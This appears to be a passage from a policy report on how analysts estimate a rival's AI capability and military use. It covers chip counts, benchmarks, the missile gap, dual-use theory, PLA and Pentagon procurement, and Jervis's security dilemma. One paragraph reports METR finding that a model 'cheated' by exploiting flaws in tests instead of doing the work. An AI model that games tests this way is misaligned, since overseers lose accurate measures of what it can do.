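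The extremes are unlikely if the three errors are independent. If every value is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90% of estimates will fall in a band whose top is only about 3.2 times its bottom. But these errors are often correlated. An analyst who suspects a rival of hiding its strength will be tempted to raise all three numbers.

Published estimates of how many chips a rival used to train a model can have wide ranges. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis from November 2026, estimates that DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model on 2,000 to 2,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but gives a possible range of 750 to 6,000. For the smaller V4 Flash, the possible range is 250 to 4,500.

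A new method can identify which chips a developer used to train a model. Before training, software fills the model with random numbers, dividing the work among the processor cores on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so they leave different patterns. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs found the Blackwell pattern in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, although the United States has not licensed any Blackwell chips for export to China. The method correctly identified the chips behind all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

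The pattern shows only which chip started the training, and the rest may have run on other chips. It does not show whether the chips were in China, whether the company rented them legally in Malaysia, or whether anyone broke the law. The method also works only on open-weight models.

If these estimates are about right, a few thousand good chips are enough to train one of China's best models. V4 Pro's 2,500 Blackwell chips have roughly 0.3% of the computing power of the 2 million H100-equivalents in China. Knowing whether the national total is 1.5 million or 3 million would therefore do little to help an American analyst judge whether China could train another such model. It would help more in estimating how many experiments Chinese researchers can run before training and how many users the model can serve afterwards.

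### DeepSeek in January 2025

A prominent mistake about a rival's AI came from confusing the cost of one training run with the cost of a whole research programme. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had built it on V3, whose technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full price of matching American AI.

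On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion, as investors worried that good AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. Trump called the release of R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Some people in Washington took it as proof that export controls had failed, while members of Congress from both parties asked for tighter ones. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales of the H20.

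DeepSeek's chips were also in dispute. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have imported legally. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but believed many were weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. Both estimates are consistent with DeepSeek's figure of 2,048, since a company can use a small part of its chips for one training run.

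Later evidence has supported DeepSeek's account of the size of its training run. Unemployment Labs calculated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips and found in it the pattern that Hopper chips leave. But the legal H800 and the banned H100 leave the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether DeepSeek had banned chips. In an article for ChinaTalk, Corvino raised DeepSeek's stated chip-hours by half because he thinks Chinese companies have strong reasons to under-report. He may be right about the motive, but he gives no direct evidence that DeepSeek under-reported.

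The US government later tested Chinese models itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, to evaluate them. In 2025, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's R1 had been a real achievement, but the investors and officials who treated it as a sign that China had caught up were wrong.

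### Testing the models that outsiders can obtain

The choice of tests can change how far behind a rival's model appears to be. On the tests DeepSeek selected, its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran the model on its own tests and found it about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before V4 Pro.

CAISI estimated the models' abilities using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them and equals σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two match. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then rescaled them so that every additional 200 points of ability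 triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

The gap varied widely between tests. On one set of mathematics competition problems, V4 Pro solved 97% and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a private test in which models rewrote programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On hacking challenges they were 32% and 71%, though CAISI had to infer V4 Pro's score from a sample. One explanation is that developers prepare their models for well-known public tests, or that the questions have leaked into the training data. A private test avoids most of these problems. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

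Part of CAISI's job is to support American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral party. Its method gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. An analyst who cared mainly about mathematics would find almost no gap. But its report includes results that favour DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

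Other recent estimates of the lag differ from CAISI's partly because they measure different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. This compares countries only indirectly, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found two Chinese models to be four to seven months behind, but tested them only on cyber tasks.

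A lag measured in months can also be misleading when the pace of progress changes. If American models improve twice as fast this year as last, a Chinese model that is still eight months behind is further behind in ability. Analysts should therefore judge what a rival can do by the tasks its models complete, and use the lag mainly to follow the competition over time.

### The same model can get very different scores

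Evaluators who have full access to a model can still get contradictory results. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

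The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with its competitors, while the other harness gives a better idea of what OpenAI can get out of Astra. An intelligence agency wants to know what a rival can get out of its model, but it can usually measure only how the model performs in a standard harness. CAISI, for instance, ran V4 Pro with a simple general-purpose harness and a fixed budget. DeepSeek's engineers, or an army that had spent a year building tools around the model, might get better results.

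METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model finishes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the work. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the higher number is not a sensible estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but a government that wanted to alarm people could quote it.

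These differences between set-ups are larger than most of the lags between American and Chinese models. An analyst who compares an American score from one set-up with a Chinese score from another could find a lead of several months, or none, because of the set-ups alone.

### Models that the rival keeps back

A published model shows the minimum its developer could do when training finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how far the best model can be ahead of the best public one. METR evaluated an early version in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI compared only publicly released models that spring, so its estimate of an eight-month lag does not account for Mythos. A Chinese analyst had no way to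 test the model and had to decide how far to trust Anthropic's own description of it.

To estimate the gap between two countries' AI capabilities from their published models, an analyst needs to know how long each side waits before publishing. Suppose American companies release models three months after finishing them and Chinese companies after one month. If Chinese models come out eight months after comparable American ones, they were finished ten months later. If Chinese companies instead waited six months and American companies one, the gap between finished models would be three months. Outsiders can see the gap between releases but mostly have to guess how long each side waited. This is hardest for armed forces, whose models leave almost no public trace apart from occasional procurement records.

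Espionage also makes a rival's AI capability harder to estimate. If China had copied an unreleased American model, for example, tests of Chinese models would not show it. Eric Drexler, a technology theorist, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a state cannot be sure what its rival has developed independently, what the rival has stolen, or how much the rival knows about the state's own AI. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems.

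American officials also accuse Chinese companies of training on the answers of American models, which the Chinese government denies. In this technique, known as distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The best evidence is in the American companies' records of who asked what, which outsiders can't easily check. Other signs are ambiguous. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, for example, but it could have picked this up from the many web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

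If Chinese companies are distilling American models, as charged, an analyst who works only from chip counts will underrate their models, because distillation lets a company get good results with less computing power. An analyst who relies on test scores will overrate what the companies could do alone. If American companies managed to block distillation, their Chinese competitors might fall further behind even with the same number of chips. Distillation also can't easily produce a model better than the one being copied, which fits a pattern in which Chinese models follow closely and rarely lead. However, the same pattern could arise because Chinese companies have fewer chips.

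### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies made a comparable estimate after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 they judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Historians usually give the true number as four, fewer than the United States had.

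The overestimate of Soviet missiles lasted so long partly because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the flights stopped in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down. Analysts who found no missile bases could suppose that the bases were somewhere else. The estimates also described what Soviet factories could build with a great effort, and many readers took this as a forecast of what they would build. Nikita Khrushchev reinforced the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, argued for higher numbers than the Army and Navy did. The dispute ended after Corona satellites, which returned their first film in August 1960, had photographed enough of the country.

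A similar mistake about AI would probably start with an estimate of what China could build. SemiAnalysis calculated that if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of dies (the silicon part of a chip) a year. But a finished chip also needs special memory, and China makes very little of it. Mainly for this reason, Epoch AI expects only 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, about half of them with a slower kind of memory. An analyst who counted only the dies would overstate Huawei's output several times over, much as the estimates of the 1950s overstated the Soviet missile force.

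An estimate of a rival's capability is also suspect if no evidence could count against it. Suppose officials say China has a secret model better than any American one, and no trace of it appears. They could conclude that they were wrong or that China is hiding it well. If they always choose the second explanation, they will never correct a mistake. A model that good should have some visible effects, such as unexplained electricity use, better cyberattacks or the disappearance of leading researchers from public work. None of these would be proof, but if all of them were missing for a year or two, the claim should become less credible.

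A state could also underestimate its rival. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA had recently named mid-1953 as the most likely date. Before January 2025, many Americans assumed that Chinese AI was further behind than it was.

Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles because a missile launcher has one purpose and anyone can count launchers in a good photograph. Photographs of data centres are much less informative, so an error about a rival's AI capability could last longer. Analysts can make such errors easier to catch by making predictions that others can check. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory will run out in 2026 and that Chinese memory alone would limit Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If engineers take apart Huawei's chips in 2027 and find Chinese memory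 in millions of them, its output estimate was too low.

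## Telling military use from civilian use

A state can accurately estimate a rival's AI capability and still not know how the rival uses it. How hard this is to find out depends partly on the technology. An outsider can tell a battleship from a cargo ship at a glance, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 paper by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain why states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Almost every weapon is related to a civilian technology, so calling a technology dual use explains little. The paper instead rates technologies on two scales.

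The first scale, distinguishability between military and civilian use, has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: warships have large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lack, whereas some of the agents used in both medicine and biological weapons are microscopic.
- Development pathways: if the military and civilian versions need the same equipment and methods, a state can get a long way towards a weapon while doing civilian work.
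- Deployment patterns: in the 1970s the superpowers launched civilian rockets from large above-ground sites and kept their missiles in silos at isolated ranges.
- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the more time other states have to notice.

When a technology scores high on one attribute and low on another, Vaynman and Volpe judge which attribute matters most in that case, without a fixed formula.

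The second scale, integration, rises with the range of a technology's uses and falls with the cost of each additional unit. The two researchers score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but few civilian ones beyond avalanche control.

Integration matters because inspectors also see things they did not come to check. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones could also learn the weak points of other drones, the country's capacity to make more in wartime, and trade secrets about commercial models. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals much less about a country's non-nuclear forces.

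An arms control agreement therefore needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspection can do more damage when integration is high. Combining the two scales gives four situations, and the table shows how many historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe placed in each.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Permissive zone: few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970) | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them (6, including nuclear technology) |
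| High integration | Disclosure constraint: states limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence (16, including warships) | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (5, including cyber weapons) |

Anti-satellite weapons fall in the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so only close inspection could distinguish the two purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that sharing the information inspectors would need could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

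### Twenty-four technologies, and a forecast about AI

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 weapons and weapon platforms, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States therefore asked to inspect both space and missile sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits in the 1970s. Satellite cameras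 had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American estimate that focused on differences between the rockets themselves.

They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. In the dead zone, states reached no agreement on cyber weapons, recent drones or motor vehicles, and none on weapons in space after 1970. The treaty banning biological weapons has no verification system.

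The researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, which makes these results less conclusive. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet the researchers classed chemical weapons, which have a strict inspection treaty, as a detection problem, and biological weapons, which have no such treaty, as part of the dead zone. They also counted the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, even though their data list no attempt to negotiate one.

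Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in opaque code. They also expect AI to spread so widely that showing one algorithm to an inspector could expose many other systems. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour than on who may possess which systems.

However, AI is not among the 24 technologies. The data set leaves out anything that only improves other weapons, such as electricity, and Vaynman and Volpe call AI an enabling technology. The exclusion is reasonable, because states would gain little from limiting electricity, so the lack of an electricity treaty proves nothing. But it makes their forecast about AI an extrapolation. The forecast also concerns treaties. A government that wants no treaty still has to work out what a rival's data centre is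 for, and for that, distinguishability matters more than integration.

### A frontier model, a missile and a reactor

The table uses the same attributes to compare a frontier model with two older technologies. In the first four rows, "High" means that the attribute makes military use easy to recognise.

| | Frontier model | Long-range ballistic missile | Nuclear power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Low | High | Low |
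| Development pathways | Low | High | Low |
| Deployment patterns | Low for software, higher inside a weapon | High | Low |
| Conversion speed | Low for desk work, higher for weapons | High | Low to medium |
| Integration | High | Low | Low |

A frontier model is a set of files, and the military copy can be identical to the civilian one or differ only in a short round of fine-tuning, which costs far less than the long training run they share. An army can run its copy in an ordinary data centre, where nothing on the outside reveals the user. Converting a civilian model to military use is fast when the task resembles office work, such as summarising intelligence reports, and much slower when the model has to guide a weapon.

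The missile scores high because it has had its own designs, silos and mobile launchers since about 1970. A space rocket could carry a warhead, but it would need a vehicle that survives re-entry, and it would still stand in the open on a known launch pad.

Vaynman and Volpe find military and civilian nuclear technology hard to distinguish on all four attributes, though they have in mind mainly the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A power reactor on its own is slightly easier to judge, because the best plutonium for weapons comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in the core. The most common type of reactor has to shut down before anyone can remove the fuel, so outsiders may notice an unusual number of shutdowns. Still, India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

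A frontier model is more like a nuclear reactor than a missile, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. But AI is more integrated with other military and civilian activities, so inspections could reveal more. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they did not expect the inspectors to learn about the rest of the West German armed forces. They also saw that inspections could show Moscow they were not building a bomb. Inspectors at a large AI data centre might find a hospital, a bank and an air force using neighbouring machines.

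### One model through four stages

Hickey, who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, argues that the ease of telling military from civilian use varies over a model's development, which he divides into inputs, capabilities, system use and deployment. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company trains a general model at the Horinger data centre, sells it to the public and later supplies a copy to the army.

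Hickey rates the inputs to AI by how easily military use can be told from civilian use, and scores data low, algorithms very low and compute low to medium. An observer may be able to tell from heat and power use that someone at Horinger is training a large model, but not why. Hickey observes that battlefield equipment usually needs durable and reliable chips more than the fastest ones, so an order for rugged chips would be a better sign of military use than an order for advanced ones. But an army can use ordinary data-centre chips to sort satellite images or design weapons.

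Once the company has trained the model, outsiders may be able to test its capabilities. Hickey expects these tests to reveal less about a model's purpose as models become more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Unusual skill in a military speciality would be suspicious in a narrow model, but a frontier model is good at so many things that the skill might not be a sign of military use. Tests of the public version also miss anything the army has added to its own version.

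At the system use stage, engineers connect the model to data, software and sometimes machinery. Anyone who saw the company fine-tune it on radar images of warships would have a strong clue that its use was military, but few outsiders would see that. Hickey rates distinguishability as medium for software and high for hardware, because weapons are specialised and armed forces have to test them. His example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that was poorly suited to stopping Russian missiles. He says this allowed the United States to signal in 2009 that the system was aimed at Iran. A more general model might handle more types of missile and so make such a signal less convincing, although the interceptors would still have a limited range.

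System use is therefore the first stage at which an observer could reliably tell the model's purpose, and only if the system includes military hardware. If the army wants a planning assistant for its headquarters, an observer may see nothing until deployment. Even then the observer would probably learn of it from a contract, an intercept or an informant.

For deployment, Hickey proposes a conversion rate, which is the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability that produced it. If a new model is 20% better at civilian work and makes military staff 18% more effective, the rate is 0.9. A rate near 1 means that civilian and military progress are hard to separate. Hickey thought the rate was low in 2024 because models were unreliable and armed forces had barely adopted them. The idea is useful, but a foreign analyst has no good way to measure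 the military gain, and the army's own commanders may not know it either.

The stages also overlap. The company can keep fine-tuning its public model while the army adapts a copy, so an observer who correctly called the model civilian in March could be wrong about a copy in April. Observers have to ask what purpose each copy serves for its user.

### Civilian suppliers to the Chinese military

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked for the policy's effects in procurement records. They collected 2,857 notices in which the People's Liberation Army announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners,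 and the researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

Of those 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors", two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies still got most of the money. Their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for the nontraditional vendors. The state-owned electronics group CETC alone won 90 contracts.

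Universities without prominent military links also won contracts. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose tracker rates the military ties of Chinese universities, had listed the university as low risk. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and left out another eight. A foreign university that relied on the tracker to choose its research partners could easily have missed this work.

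A company without state ownership is not necessarily a civilian one. Sichuan Tengden, one of the nontraditional vendors, sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. iFlytek Digital is harder to classify. It won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation, and has close ties to iFlytek, which develops the same kinds of technology for civilians. The procurement records leave out classified purchases, and the contracts counted as "AI-related" cover virtual reality and logistics as well as language models. The contracts with published values totaled $535.5 million, a tiny share of Chinese military spending.

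*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests to suppliers from the same two years. The research covers drone swarms, deepfake tools, ship tracking and target acquisition, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A request does not prove that anyone delivered the product. But CSET also reports evidence that the PLA is using large language models trained on American-designed chips, so at least some of its AI comes from the same general technology as public chatbots.

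### Commercial models in the American military

The American armed forces use commercial models more openly. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini.

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy that ordered its branches to open more of their data to AI and set a goal of "AI model parity". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the department must arrange with its suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy memo as making this "a primary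 procurement criterion". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported a stricter requirement, that the department must deploy the models within 30 days rather than just be able to.

The U.S. War Department's intended uses of AI range from office work to combat. DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* describes plans for AI agents that would support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. The department also planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

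*AI and the DoD*, from garymarklevin's personal newsletter, is a less reliable source. It lists agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on classified networks. It adds that the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products but had difficulty removing them from those networks. If so, a commercial model had become part of the military's working systems within about a year.

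Hickey had hoped that companies' rules of use would help separate civilian and military applications. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rejected some of those limits. In remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

A Chinese analyst therefore knows that the American military has access to the leading commercial models, but not how it uses them. The same model could draft a memo or help choose a target. If the 30-day goal holds, the analyst also has reason to treat every major public release as a possible military release. Most of this evidence concerns contracts, access and plans, and little of it shows how well the models work in combat.

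### False alarms and missed weapons

An analyst can raise a false alarm by mistaking a civilian system for a military one, or can overlook a military system that looks civilian. The Space Shuttle caused something close to a false alarm. Vaynman and Volpe recount that Soviet officials feared it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow or attack their satellites, and often asked to include the shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The United States replied that it would never use the shuttle that way, but struggled to prove it.

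Western governments made the opposite error about Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that officially developed medicines. From the 1970s it was the centre of a huge biological weapons programme. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

A suspicion of military use is more likely to be a false alarm if all the evidence concerns what the AI system could do. Other signs of a false alarm are a public customer base large enough to explain the machines, computing demand that follows shopping or office hours, and links to the armed forces that run through several intermediaries. Sales by Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, are a typical ambiguous case. War on the Rocks reports that nearly 30 Chinese universities bought its products over five years, and that at least five of its university customers are on American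 or Canadian export control lists for military-related activities. The article argues that China's institutions make such sales more worrying than they would be elsewhere. But universities everywhere buy robots, and a sale looks the same whether the robot goes to a classroom or a weapons laboratory. A contract that named a military task would be much stronger evidence of military use.

An analyst may be missing a military system if a site's official purpose doesn't explain its size or secrecy. Other possible signs are that the supplier appears in military procurement notices, buys rugged hardware or radar data, or withdraws a successful product from public sale. A dedicated connection to a military network would be stronger evidence. Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Banks, for example, also run secretive data centres.

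Requiring more evidence before suspecting a site of military use reduces the number of civilian sites wrongly suspected but increases the number of military sites missed. Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 large computing sites do important military work, and that armed guards stand at 80% of the military sites and 20% of the civilian ones. An analyst who suspected every guarded site would list 80 military sites and 180 civilian ones, and would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If the analyst also required a second, independent sign that appeared at 80% of military sites and 20% of civilian ones, the list would shrink to 64 military sites and 36 civilian ones. Most of the suspicions would then be right, but the analyst would miss 36 military sites instead of 20.

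The amount of evidence a state requires before acting should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A false alarm that blocks a chip sale costs money, while one that leads to an attack could start a war.

### Visible weapons, slow conversion and better analysis

One reason to think analysts can do better than the dead zone implies is that a weapon eventually has to leave the laboratory. At its military parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, all clearly built for military use. But observation works much less well for intelligence analysis, planning and hacking, which are among the most likely military uses of a general model. Even when a drone is on parade, observers can't see how much it can decide for itself, and a software update can change that without altering its appearance.

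Converting a civilian model to military use also takes longer than copying a file. According to Hickey, a military must fit the model to its hardware, test it for new tasks, make it work with older systems and train the people who use it. A drone can carry only a small processor and may not have time to wait for an answer from a distant data centre. The American 30-day goal concerns how quickly a model becomes available, and it does not remove these obstacles. A chatbot on a classified network would still need much more work to become a dependable air-defence system.

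Outsiders may have months or years to notice work on AI weapons. That time helps them only if the work is visible, and an army can test a planning assistant entirely inside its own facilities. The time may also be getting shorter, since CSET found that the PLA is using prototypes and short procurement schedules.

AI could help analysts as well as the people trying to deceive them. Hickey expects models to combine more satellite images, sensor readings and documents than any human team could read, so a deceiver would have to fake all of them consistently. But models also make fakes easier to produce, and a rival could plant misleading data for an analyst's model to find. He leaves open which effect will be larger.

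The research on Chinese procurement shows the benefit in practice. McFaul and colleagues used language models to identify AI-related notices and extract the winners, bids and prices, then checked a sample by hand. They could do this because the PLA had published the notices. A better model would not help if the PLA stopped publishing them.

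## Judging a rival's intentions and deciding whether to race

Even if an analyst in Washington knew how strong China's AI is and which machines at Horinger the Chinese army rents, the United States would still have to judge what China wants. A state that wants only to be safe calls for a different response from one that wants to dominate, but both kinds of state build data centres and say they are peaceful.

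### How two peaceful states come to fear each other

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that are content with what they have still arm against one another. He began with Rousseau's story of a group of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to anything else, but a man who leaves to chase a rabbit is sure to eat, and a man who stays while others leave goes hungry. Each will therefore stay only if he expects the others to stay, so one man's doubt about another can ruin the hunt even if no one is greedy.

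States also have reason to doubt a rival's peaceful intentions because a peaceful government cannot bind its successors, and much of what it does for its own safety makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. That navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis thought that fear grows fastest when governments do not understand that their defensive arms can frighten a rival. A government that knows its own arms are defensive assumes that its rival knows it too. If the rival objects or arms in reply, the government sees no innocent explanation and concludes that the rival is planning an attack. It then arms further, and the rival reasons about it in the same way. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that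 felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them, which implied that Soviet fear of NATO was proof of Soviet guilt.

Planners can also overlook the peaceful option. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended that Britain build one. Jervis noticed that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither country would build.

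### When defence looks like attack

In Jervis's theory, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
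| Preparations look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get warning of it | Doubly stable |

When preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack, peaceful states can recognise one another, get early warning of an aggressor, and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. A line of forts, for example, cannot be used to invade another country. When the two kinds of preparation look alike, other states can learn little about a state's aims from what it buys. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival means to expand, and then sees it build a huge data centre. If 90% of expansionist states and 80% of peaceful ones would build such a centre, the chance rises only to about 33%. If just 20% of peaceful states would build it, the chance rises to about 66%.

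The difference between attack and defence is separate from distinguishability, which is about telling military use from civilian use. An army, for example, can use an AI that finds software flaws to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's.

Jervis counted a secure second-strike capability as an advantage for the defence. A state that can always retaliate does not have to answer every increase in its rival's weapons, and it gains nothing by striking first. As long as both the United States and China have that ability, their AI competition belongs in the upper right of the table. Rendall and colleagues describe how it could move to the upper left. If a country worried, even without good reason, that AI would help an enemy destroy its nuclear forces, it might be quick to fire in a crisis.

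### Reassuring a state that means to expand

A government that fears the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake and treat an aggressive rival as a peaceful one. Many people in Britain blamed the First World War partly on needless hostility, and in the 1930s they were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, so Britain tried to conciliate him. Jervis observes that this policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a peaceful Germany, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

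In January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that German rearmament was defensive, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any group of countries to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. It was a good question, but asking whether a rival wants more strength than it needs for defense can mislead a state that underestimates how threatening it looks to that rival. At the London naval conference in 1930, the Americans wanted Japan to have 60% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and Japan wanted 70%. The Japanese delegation took the American position as a sign that the United States wanted to be able to attack.

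How long a state can wait for better evidence of a rival's intentions depends on what it would lose by being deceived. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait because it was an island and could still stop an aggressor after the aggressor's aims became clear. Austria could not, because it had strong neighbours. Many people who argue about China's AI differ in the same way. Someone who expects the benefits of AI to spread slowly can accept the risk of misjudging Beijing for a few years, but someone who expects the first superintelligence to give a decisive lead cannot.

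### Export controls seen from Washington and Beijing

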